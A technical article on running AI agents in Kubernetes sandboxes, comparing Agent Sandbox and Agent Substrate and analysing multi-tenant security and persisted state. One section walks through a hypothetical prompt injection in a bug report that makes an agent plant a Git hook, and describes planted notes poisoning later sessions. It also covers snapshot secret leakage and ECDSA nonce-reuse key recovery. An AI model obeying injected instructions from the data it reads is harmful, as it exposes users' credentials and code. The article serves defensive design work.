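Warm pools require software to match a running pod to a user, a step that an ordinary Sandbox doesn't have. A mistake in this matching could give one user another user's files.

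If two workers try to change the same Sandbox at once, the Kubernetes API server rejects the change based on an outdated copy, and that worker must retry. But the controller decides using a local copy of the cluster's objects, which can lag behind the API server. Release 0.4.3 of Agent Sandbox fixed duplicate adoptions caused by this lag. The controller now records the adopted Sandbox's name on the claim, so it can check whether the claim already has one. The same release added protection against adopting Sandboxes from a different Kubernetes namespace.

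The software that uses the claim can still send data to the wrong pod. The Python client's direct mode discards a stored IP address only after an error, and there may be no error if Kubernetes has since given that address to another pod that answers normally. According to Agent Sandbox, the controller puts the claim's name and UID in the pod's metadata, so a dispatcher can check them before it sends a user's token or files. In the Managed Agents example, each warm pod waits for a session ID and accepts it from any sender. A network rule that admits only the dispatcher prevents other pods from sending one first.

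### Using each sandbox once

When a session ends in that example, the controller deletes its sandbox and the pool creates a new one. The next user therefore can't find the previous user's files, and a process left running can't control the next user's session. If a fixed set of workers takes one session after another instead, all sessions on a worker share the same /workspace directory.

Agent Sandbox makes an experimental exception for reinforcement learning, reusing a sandbox for repeated attempts at the same problem. After each attempt, it restores the code repository to a saved state, stops leftover processes and empties /tmp. It then checks the repository and discards the sandbox if the repository differs from the saved state. In a test with 50 problems and 40 attempts at each, reuse cut the total time from 944 to 416 seconds and the number of claims from 1,987 to 81. The attempts did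 no work, so the test measured only overhead, and real tasks would gain proportionally less.

By default, the reset does not check installed Python packages or Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, so code from one attempt could change either and affect the next. The developers warn that this can bias training results without causing a visible error, and they supply a test that runs the same task twice and compares the outputs. A training team that owns every attempt can accept this risk. If a sandbox were reused between customers, however, code left by one customer could access the next customer's data.

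## Sharing a few pods among many suspended agents

Waking a suspended Sandbox requires creating a pod for it. That works for a few thousand agents, but with a very large number of mostly idle agents, the operator's costs are high whether or not their pods keep running.

If 10,000 agents each keep a pod running with 1 GiB reserved, they hold almost 10 TiB of memory. If each agent is active 2% of the time, only about 200 are active at any moment. Platform Engineering's *Introducing Agent Substrate*, a sponsored article by Abdel Sghiouar of Google, argues that millions of idle pods would reach Kubernetes' pod limits and exhaust the control plane's memory before they exhausted the budget.

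Suspending the agents frees their memory but gives the control plane more work. A million agents that each wake ten times a day cause about 116 wake-ups a second on average, and the API server, the scheduler and a kubelet must handle a new pod for each one. Royal and Hockin cited this load as the reason for Agent Substrate, which Google released as open source in May 2026.

### Actors and workers

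Agent Substrate separates the agent from the pod. An actor is the logical agent, with its own name, memory and files. It continues to exist when it isn't running. A worker is a pod that hosts at most one actor at a time.

Administrators define two custom resources in Kubernetes. A WorkerPool sets how many workers to keep ready, and an ActorTemplate describes a kind of actor, including its container image. Agent Substrate keeps records of the actors in its own database, by default Redis or Valkey, rather than as Kubernetes objects. In *Making Running Optional*, Fajobi (2026) explains that the two are stored separately because an administrator edits a template only occasionally, while an actor's record changes every time the actor is resumed or suspended.

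When an administrator creates a template, Agent Substrate starts the program once and saves a "golden snapshot". It restores every new actor from this snapshot instead of starting it from its image. The first golden snapshot takes 60 to 90 seconds, according to a deployment guide from kagent, a framework for running agents on Kubernetes.

### One request to a sleeping actor

Suppose agent-42 is a suspended actor and a user sends it a message. Fajobi and the kagent guide describe these steps, both from releases before version 1.0:

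1. The client looks up agent-42.team-a.actors.resources.substrate.ate.dev. DNS returns the address of a router, whichever worker the actor last used.
2. The router reads the actor's name from the request and asks Agent Substrate's control plane to make sure the actor is running. If it already is, the router goes straight to step 6.
3. The control plane locks the actor's record and picks a free, compatible worker from its database. The Kubernetes scheduler takes no part, because the worker's pod is already running.
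4. A service on the worker's node, called atelet, fetches the snapshot.
5. A helper program inside the worker pod restores the actor. With gVisor, memory loads on demand, as with GKE Pod snapshots.
6. The router opens an encrypted connection to the worker. A listener there checks the router's identity and forwards the request only to the actor currently assigned to that worker.
7. When the work is done, the control plane has the actor saved to object storage, clears the assignment and returns the worker to the pool. kagent does this after each turn of a chat.

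A request is therefore enough to wake an actor, whereas a suspended Sandbox stays unreachable until a program sets it to `Running`. Agent Substrate can also pause an actor, which keeps the snapshot on the node's disk. Resuming on the same node avoids downloading the snapshot, but the snapshot is lost if the node fails.

The database cannot always update an actor's record and a worker's record in one operation, so a crash between the two updates could leave the records inconsistent. The safeguards Fajobi describes are locks, version checks and steps that the control plane can safely repeat. They matter for security as well as reliability, because a wrong assignment could send one user's request to another user's agent.

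### Sandboxes and identities for actors

Agent Substrate can run an actor under gVisor or in a Cloud Hypervisor virtual machine, and the same commands suspend and resume it in either case. The helper starts this sandbox inside the worker pod, so an administrator who checks only the pod's RuntimeClass presumably can't tell which sandbox the actor is running in.

If a hundred actors took turns on one worker and used its service account, other services could not tell them apart. According to Agent Substrate's home page, each actor instead gets signed tokens when it needs them and its own short-lived certificate under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs.

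Credentials stay outside the sandbox. A gateway adds API keys and tokens to outgoing requests that a policy allows. Agent Sandbox users have to set up similar credential proxies themselves. Baeke (2026), in *Agents that sleep on your own Kubernetes cluster with Agent Substrate*, tried the gateway with a small agent that called Claude without holding the API key.

### 250 counters on eight pods

Agent Substrate's best-known demonstration runs about 250 actors on eight worker pods. Each actor is a small Go web server that counts the requests it receives and keeps the count in memory. After a suspension, the count continues from where it stopped, which shows that the actor's memory survived the move between workers.

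The demonstration is little evidence of how many coding agents would fit on eight pods. A counter uses very little memory and finishes almost at once, whereas a coding agent may hold gigabytes and spend twenty minutes running tests, during which its worker cannot serve another agent. The agent also can't safely be suspended while it waits for a model's answer over an open connection, because external connections do not survive a checkpoint. According to the kagent guide, a coding harness such as OpenClaw occupies a worker for as long as it is active, so the pool needs roughly one worker more than the number of active harnesses. Agents in use therefore can't share workers at a ratio of 30 to 1.

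The home page for version 1.0 lists newer figures: under 500 milliseconds to resume an actor, more than 500 suspensions and resumptions a second, and ten times the density of standard container runtimes. It doesn't specify the workload or hardware. Snapshot size makes a large difference. If 500 actors with 2 GiB snapshots resumed every second, loading the full snapshots would require reading 1,000 GiB a second from storage. Loading a tenth of each would still require 100 GiB a second.

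Other published savings vary widely. The Stack's *With Agent Substrate, Google chases a Kubernetes moment for AI agents* reported a 97% gain in hardware efficiency, which matches replacing 250 pods with eight. In *Agents are sessions, not requests*, Williams and Nardini (2026) claim that companies moving developers' coding agents onto a shared cluster can cut compute costs by up to 40%. Although both work at Google, their figure is the more believable guide for coding agents.

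The repository includes a load-testing suite with a program, glutton, that uses up memory, disk space and file handles on demand. Results from glutton at several snapshot sizes would be far more informative than those from the counter. Fajobi also lists the project's long-term targets, including a billion actors per cluster and 95% of activations within 100 milliseconds, and stresses that these are goals and not measurements.

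### When more than eight actors wake

Suppose each of the 250 actors is active 2% of the time, independently of the others. On average 250 × 0.02 = 5 are active. The number N that want a worker at a given moment roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, so the chance that eight workers are too few is:

P(N > 8) = 1 − e⁻⁵ × (5⁰/0! + 5¹/1! + … + 5⁸/8!) ≈ 0.07

About 7% of the time, therefore, more than eight actors want a worker. The share of wake-ups that have to wait is higher, because an actor must wait even if exactly eight others are working, and a queue delays any actor that joins it. The Erlang C formula, which is commonly used to size call centres, gives a share of about 17%. The average wait among actors that have to queue is a third of a typical work period. If actors usually work for a minute, that is 20 seconds, so the half-second restore matters little by comparison.

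Both calculations underestimate load, because saving and restoring also occupy a worker and people tend to use their agents at the same hours. The table shows how these two factors affect the same 250 actors.

| Situation | Workers wanted on average | Time with more than eight wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actors, each active 2% of the time | 5 | 7% |
| The same, but each 3 seconds of work needs 1 more second for saving and restoring | 6.7 | 23% |
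| The same daily total as in the first row, all within an eight-hour working day | 15 | 96% of the working day |

In the last case, work arrives almost twice as fast as eight workers can handle it, so the queue grows until the evening. The operator would need 21 workers, or 12 actors per pod instead of 31, to be short of workers only about 5% of the time.

A shared trigger is even worse. If a scheduled job wakes all 250 actors at once and each needs 30 seconds, eight workers take about 16 minutes to run them all.

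The router can hold, or "park", a request until a worker is free instead of returning an error. It parks a limited number of requests and rejects the rest, because an endless queue would turn errors into timeouts. An autoscaler can add workers when most of them are occupied, but each new worker is an ordinary pod and may have to wait for a new machine. Fajobi adds that a few very active actors can monopolise the pool unless the scheduler takes account of the others; eight long coding sessions would shut out the remaining 242 actors.

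### What changes for security

With one pod per agent, an attacker who escapes the sandbox but not the pod loses access when Kubernetes deletes the pod. A worker pod, however, keeps running and receives the next actor. According to its home page, Agent Substrate scrubs the worker's local state between runs, and each restore starts a fresh gVisor kernel or virtual machine. These measures protect the next actor from leftover files and processes, but they may not protect it from an attacker who has taken over the pod's helper program, which restores that actor's memory.

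An operator can limit this by giving each customer a separate WorkerPool, because an ActorTemplate can select workers by label. Separate pools allow less sharing, however. If the 250 independent actors belong to ten customers with 25 each, every customer needs two workers to stay below the shared pool's 7% shortage, so the total rises from eight workers to 20.

Existing Kubernetes controls also cannot distinguish individual agents. Kubernetes tracks WorkerPools and ActorTemplates but not actors (InfoQ, 2026). A NetworkPolicy on a worker applies to whichever actor is there at the time, and the audit log records when Kubernetes created the worker but not that agent-42 used it from 10:02 to 10:05. Agent Sandbox's example admission policy would not help either, because it checks only Sandbox objects.

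Agent Substrate has to supply its own network controls. By default, an actor accepts incoming connections only through the router and can make outgoing connections only if an egress policy allows them. This is stricter than Agent Sandbox's default, which allows access to the public internet. To investigate an incident, a security team would have to match the control plane's record of actor assignments with the node's logs by timestamp.

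The design also adds components that every tenant has to trust:

- The control plane and its database decide which actor a worker holds. Someone who could change those records could direct a user's messages to the wrong agent.
- The router and the gateway handle all the actors' traffic, and the gateway handles their credentials.
- The snapshot store contains the memory of every sleeping agent. Anyone who can read it can read private code and conversations, and anyone who can alter a snapshot may be able to run their own code when the actor wakes.

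A platform that suspends Sandboxes with GKE Pod snapshots has a snapshot store to protect too, but with Agent Substrate the store holds nearly every agent's memory nearly all the time.

### Threat model and readiness

Michael Taufen and two colleagues shared a threat model with the project's mailing list in June. The announcement, *Substrate Threat Model* (Taufen, 2026), calls it a first pass and adds, "We probably missed some important things. Maybe even really big things!" The project later added a threat model to its repository. Fajobi reported in September that this document describes security hardening as early and lists actor identity, policy and network isolation as still under development.

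According to an August copy of Agent Substrate's README, the software was "not ready for production use" and its APIs would almost certainly change. That warning became out of date with version 1.0, which Bradstock announced on 5 November. The project's current home page has no such warning and describes identity, network isolation and credential injection as built-in features.

General availability on GKE means Google offers the software to customers for production use, but it does not show how well the boundaries withstand attack. The 1.0 release came only two months after Fajobi listed unfinished security work. Baeke, who tested the software on a local cluster two weeks after the release, does not run it in production and considers it a bit early for most customers, partly because most of them would prefer a managed service on Azure.

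### Is a pod the right unit for an agent?

The argument for giving each agent its own pod is that existing infrastructure already supports pods. CNCF (2026) cites the identities, storage and networking that developers have built for pods over the years. An agent with its own pod gets all of these, and operators' tools for monitoring, billing and access control already distinguish between pods. The Kubernetes project called Kubernetes the natural choice for hosting agents in its March post, and Agent Sandbox follows from that view.

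Supporters of actors reply that a pod reserves resources even when its agent is idle. NVIDIA's *Agent Substrate* (2026) makes this objection to running one pod per session. Sghiouar argued a year earlier that Deployments, StatefulSets and Jobs were a good basis for agents, and still thinks so for agents that behave like ordinary services. The exceptions are coding agents, which run unreviewed code, and personal agents, which exist for weeks but are active for only minutes of that time.

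Both sides would keep pods. CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* (2026) describes workers as long-running pods that Kubernetes continues to schedule, connect and secure. InfoQ compares a worker to a node and an ActorTemplate to a pod's specification. As this comparison suggests, the drawback is that the operator now runs a second scheduler, with its own database and network layer, on top of the Kubernetes scheduler.

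For 250 small agents, that overhead is hard to justify. At 250 MiB each, their pods would need about 61 GiB, which fits on one large machine, and the kagent guide recommends a machine with 16 GB just to try Agent Substrate. The overhead is easier to justify for tens of thousands of agents that sleep most of the day and hold little memory. An operator whose agents work for hours at a time, or whose customers insist on their own pods, gains much less from actors and can stay with one pod per agent. kagent can run some agents as ordinary Deployments and others as actors, so a platform can choose for each agent.

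## What saved state carries into later sessions

Restoring a volume or snapshot brings back anything an attacker left in it along with the user's work. A stronger sandbox runtime doesn't prevent this, because the later session opens its own files and resumes its own memory without crossing any boundary.

### Files, scripts and notes

Suppose agent-42 spends Monday sorting bug reports, one of which contains an injected instruction. The sandbox has no internet access or credentials that day, so there is nothing to steal. The instruction makes the agent add a Git hook, a script that Git runs before each commit, to the repository in /workspace. On Thursday the user gives the agent a token and internet access and asks it to publish a fix. When the agent commits the fix, the hook runs with access to both the token and the internet.

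Saved files can break the rule against combining untrusted input, sensitive access and outside communication in one session, even when each session seems to follow it. An operator who applies the rule has to count saved files as untrusted input if any earlier session read untrusted text.

Shell start-up files and the activation script of a Python virtual environment also run automatically. An agent's notes can affect a later session without being executed, because the model reads them at the start as its own earlier conclusions. A planted line about how to deploy the project may look like any other lesson. In the panel discussion that Superuser reported, Hema Bontha of NVIDIA called this the "sleeping agent" problem.

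For long-term memory, Podala Narasimha recommends recording which user, tool and session each entry came from and how far to trust it. Content from untrusted tools needs review before it enters memory. Each tenant and agent has a separate store, and the operator can return a store to an earlier state after an attack. For code, comparing versions in Git shows changes to tracked files but not to hooks, which Git doesn't track. A fresh clone doesn't copy the old hooks.

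These recommendations rest on design arguments. Podala Narasimha did not measure how often a planted note affects a later session or how many planted notes a reviewer would catch.

### Data left for another user

Reusing a sandbox or a name can expose one user's files to another. If an operator names volume claims after account numbers and later reissues a number, the new customer's Sandbox attaches the old customer's disk. The operator can prevent this by never reusing a claim name.

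Snapshots can also carry state between agents, since GKE could restore one agent from another's memory if the policy did not group snapshots by Sandbox. Google Cloud's guide for Agent Sandbox sets up this grouping. It also says that a managed folder limits a sandbox to its own snapshots, but its commands grant read and write access to the whole bucket to a service account shared by every sandbox from the template. Code that obtained this account's credentials could read or replace another agent's saved memory. Agent Sandbox's default network policy blocks the metadata server that issues these credentials, so the danger is greatest where an administrator has allowed access to that server. Google Cloud also offers a `tokenSource` setting, `federatedP4SA`, under which the node's service account creates a short-lived token for a single storage path.

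### Secrets on disk and in memory

A volume contains the secrets that programs wrote to files, such as a token in a repository's configuration. A memory snapshot contains many more, including environment variables, decrypted keys and the tokens of every open session. A microVM snapshot also includes the guest kernel's file cache, so it may hold secrets from files the agent has deleted. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) treats handling such secrets as a basic problem of saving memory.

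The surest way to keep credentials out of saved state is a credential proxy, which keeps the real token outside the sandbox. If the sandbox must hold a credential, a short lifetime makes the saved copy useless sooner. An operator could also have gVisor run a program around each save and restore to erase keys and fetch new ones. Erasing every copy of a key is difficult in languages such as Python, which may leave several copies of a string in memory.

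gVisor's documented checkpoint options include compression but not encryption, so the storage system has to handle encryption. Ordinary disk encryption protects the data if someone steals the disk. It doesn't keep out a person or program with permission to read the storage bucket, because the storage service decrypts the data for them. A separate key for each customer limits the damage if one key leaks, and lets the operator make all of a customer's remaining copies unreadable by destroying that customer's key.

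### Permissions that a restore brings back

A snapshot taken before an administrator revokes a permission still contains any token or open file that depended on it. Revoking a token works if the receiving service checks with the issuer, but some services accept any correctly signed token until it expires. An open file may also stay readable, because Linux generally checks a file's permissions when a program opens it, not at each read.

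Two flaws in containerd let a checkpoint override the current rules when a container was restored. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53492* (2026) describes how a checkpoint's metadata could give a restored container access to devices and directories on the node that Kubernetes had not allocated to it. A Google bulletin from September, reproduced in OffSeq's *GCP-2026-061* (2026), reports that containerd took the restored processes' user, capabilities and seccomp filter from the checkpoint. A crafted checkpoint could therefore run processes as root with no seccomp filter in a pod whose specification forbade both. containerd's status reports hid this by showing the requested settings instead of the actual ones.

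By the same mechanism, an untampered checkpoint made before an administrator tightened the seccomp profile would resume under the old profile. containerd 2.2.7 and 2.3.4 disable this kind of restore by default. GKE's standard nodes were not affected because they lack CRIU, and Pod snapshots don't use the faulty code.

GKE compares the pod's security settings before it restores a full snapshot, so a pod with tighter settings starts without the snapshot. However, it does not compare the service account's name, and the account's roles are not part of the pod.

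Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents a runtime that rechecks permissions whenever it copies an agent from a checkpoint. Agent libOS runs agents as processes inside a Python program and requires their file, shell and network operations to go through it. It records each permission as a capability, which names a resource and the operations allowed on it, and may have an expiry date or a limited number of uses. To start a copy from a checkpoint, Agent libOS does the following:

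1. It gives the copied processes new identities and discards any model actions that were still pending.
2. It checks the saved capabilities against those the source holds now, and removes any that somebody has revoked, that have expired or that had a limited number of uses.
3. It applies the current task's limits to the rest.

In set notation, the copy's inherited permissions obey:

copy ⊆ saved ∩ current ∩ task limits

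The copy gets only the permissions that are in both the saved set and the current set, so it can't regain a revoked permission or inherit one granted after the checkpoint.

Zhang tested the runtime with 33 tasks that attempted allowed and forbidden actions, all scripted rather than chosen by a model. With every check in place, none of the 119 actions that took effect was unauthorised. With the limit on forked copies removed, one of 120 was unauthorised and one task failed its safety check. The limit therefore matters in at least one case, but one case is weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker. Zhang also ran 12 workflows with a live model. These tested restarts and injected instructions but not revocation, and all passed their safety checks.

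Agent libOS controls only the operations that go through it. It provides no kernel-level sandbox and does not encrypt saved data, so an operator would still need to run it on top of gVisor or Kata and use encrypted storage.

### Several copies with the same random numbers

Programs usually get a seed from the operating system and use a random number generator to calculate a sequence of numbers from it. A snapshot saves the generator's position in that sequence, so every copy started from the snapshot continues with the same numbers. *Random generator state cloning*, in the manual for the Mbed TLS cryptographic library, warns about this when several copies run at once and when one snapshot is resumed repeatedly. The problem could affect every agent on a platform such as Agent Substrate, which starts all actors of one kind from a single golden snapshot.

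If Alice's and Bob's sandboxes start from the same snapshot, a program in each may generate the same "random" login token, and Alice can then use hers to log in to Bob's. Repeated numbers can also expose a signing key. In the ECDSA signature scheme, a signer with private key d picks a new random number k for each message. The signature consists of r, which depends on k, and

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

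where h is the message's hash and n is a public constant. If two copies hold the same key and sign different messages with the same k, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) and d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r, both mod n.

Many libraries now derive k from the key and the message to prevent this, but the general problem remains for tokens and identifiers.

Copies restored from the same snapshot may also share a memory layout. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make exploits harder to write, but this protection may fail when an attacker can learn the layout from another copy. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) notes this risk and suggests replacing the snapshot periodically or changing the layout while loading it.

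Older Linux kernels could produce the same random bits each time they resumed from the same snapshot. MicroVMs can fix this with a virtual device called VMGenID. According to AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024), it gives the guest a new 128-bit random value at every restore, which the guest kernel uses to reseed its random number generator. The slides describe this method as "slightly racy", presumably because guest code may run briefly before the kernel responds. Firecracker has added the device, and Linux has supported it since version 5.18.

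Reseeding the kernel does not reseed programs that keep their own generators. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* says that there is no generic solution for these and advises against using them before the snapshot. It also tells operators to delete the seed file that the system saves at start-up, and warns that all copies report the same boot identifier. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, written for its Lambda MicroVMs, gives more specific advice:

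- Create identifiers and secrets after the copy starts, or replace them in a hook that runs at that point.
- Use libraries that take their random numbers from the operating system, such as Python's `secrets` module.
- Use AWS's patched version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

gVisor had a related problem in its own network code. It saved the secrets used to choose the starting sequence numbers of TCP connections, which should be hard for outsiders to guess. All copies of a checkpoint therefore shared these secrets. A change to gVisor (2026) leaves them out of the checkpoint and generates new ones at each restore.

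Programs under gVisor can read `/proc/gvisor/checkpoint` to find out when to replace their own seeds. The read waits for the next checkpoint, then returns "resume" in the original sandbox and "restore" in a copy.

### Old software in a restored session

A memory snapshot includes loaded program code, so a restored process keeps running a vulnerable library even if somebody has replaced the file on disk. A microVM snapshot also includes the guest kernel, so a guest saved before the fix for Copy Fail would resume with the flaw even on a fully patched node.

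GKE's matching rules prevent some of this, because a full snapshot does not match a pod with a new image name or a different gVisor version. The `rootfs-only` setting skips the comparison of pod specifications, so it can bring back old packages the agent installed. A virtual environment on a volume can also bring back old packages, even without a snapshot.

A snapshot taken today of a session that began in June may still contain code from June, so the snapshot's date doesn't reliably show how old its code is. The operator should record when each session last started from an image and force a fresh start after an important fix. The user then loses the running session but can keep the files, and the new sandbox can install current versions of its packages.

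### Short-lived or long-lived sandboxes

Podala Narasimha wants sandboxes to be "ephemeral and per session". The paper's example has a read-only root file system and a small scratch volume that disappears with the pod. Bontha describes agents as running in a short "deploy-execute-kill loop" that leaves nothing in memory for the next one. Google Cloud's guide instead argues for keeping an agent's state, so that the agent can pause long work and resume it without losing its conversation history or intermediate results.

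The positions are closer than they appear. Podala Narasimha's stated reason for a fresh start is to prevent contamination between users, which a sandbox dedicated to one user also does. The paper also allows long-term memory outside the sandbox, under the controls described above. The stronger reason for a fresh start is that injected files can affect the same user's later sessions, but neither side has measured how often this happens or how much work would have to be redone after a fresh start.

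A middle design starts a new sandbox for every session and carries over only chosen files:

1. The agent puts the files it wants to keep in one directory.
2. After the session, a program outside the sandbox copies ordinary files of expected types and rejects links, hooks and start-up scripts.
3. The program scans the copies for secrets and shows a person any changes to the agent's notes or build scripts.
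4. The next session starts from the current image, installs its packages again and receives the approved files.

TenonAgent's results suggest that this could work for many coding agents, though not for those that depend on a live Python session. Source code may also pass every check and still contain a subtle backdoor. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that review quality is the only control against such harmful changes.

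Agent Sandbox's guide for Anthropic's Managed Agents describes a setup close to the middle design. Anthropic stores the conversation, so the sandbox on the customer's cluster can start fresh for each session. The worker program downloads the agent's skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts, then runs the tool calls and writes finished files to `/mnt/session/outputs`. After the session goes idle and the controller deletes the sandbox, only the files in that directory remain on the cluster, provided the operator has put the directory on persistent storage.

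The guide has no step for inspecting those files. The link to each session's subfolder puts files in the right place but doesn't stop code from opening neighbouring folders, so the operator needs another access control to prevent that. Each sandbox also holds a key for the whole Anthropic environment. If hostile code copies that key out, deleting the sandbox does not revoke it.

### Deletion and evidence

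Operators need to delete saved state explicitly, because copies accumulate in several places. Deleting a Sandbox removes the volumes it owns but not separate disk snapshots or backups. On GKE, deleting a PodSnapshot object also deletes its files from the bucket, but a bucket with soft delete turned on keeps deleted files for a further period. The guide turns soft delete off to save money, which also makes deletion take effect sooner.

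Besides expiry for unused snapshots, Google Cloud's *Pod snapshot CRDs* lists a limit on the number of snapshots in each group, enforced by removing the oldest first. Zero means no limit, so an administrator who sets it to zero to avoid keeping snapshots would instead let them accumulate.

Deleting a compromised pod may not remove the attacker. If GKE took the latest matching snapshot after the break-in, the attacker's process comes back with the replacement pod. According to Google Cloud's *Restore a workload from a Pod snapshot*, an administrator can prevent this by naming an earlier snapshot in the pod's annotations or by deleting the snapshot policy, though deleting the policy stops restores for all the pods it covers.

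That last option is useful because investigators may want the snapshot. It can show which processes were running, what they had decrypted and which files they had open. Deleting every sandbox at the end of its session destroys this evidence. Logs from inside the sandbox are a poor substitute, since hostile code can falsify them. In the Superuser panel, Janet Kuo of Google said that logging should therefore run outside the sandbox, and that Agent Sandbox traces each sandbox's operations without looking into its memory.

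An operator who uses short-lived sandboxes can still take a snapshot when an alarm goes off and copy it to storage that no agent can access. The copy contains the user's secrets, so few people should be able to read it. Investigators should restore it only on a separate cluster with no network access, because restoring it also restarts the attacker's program.
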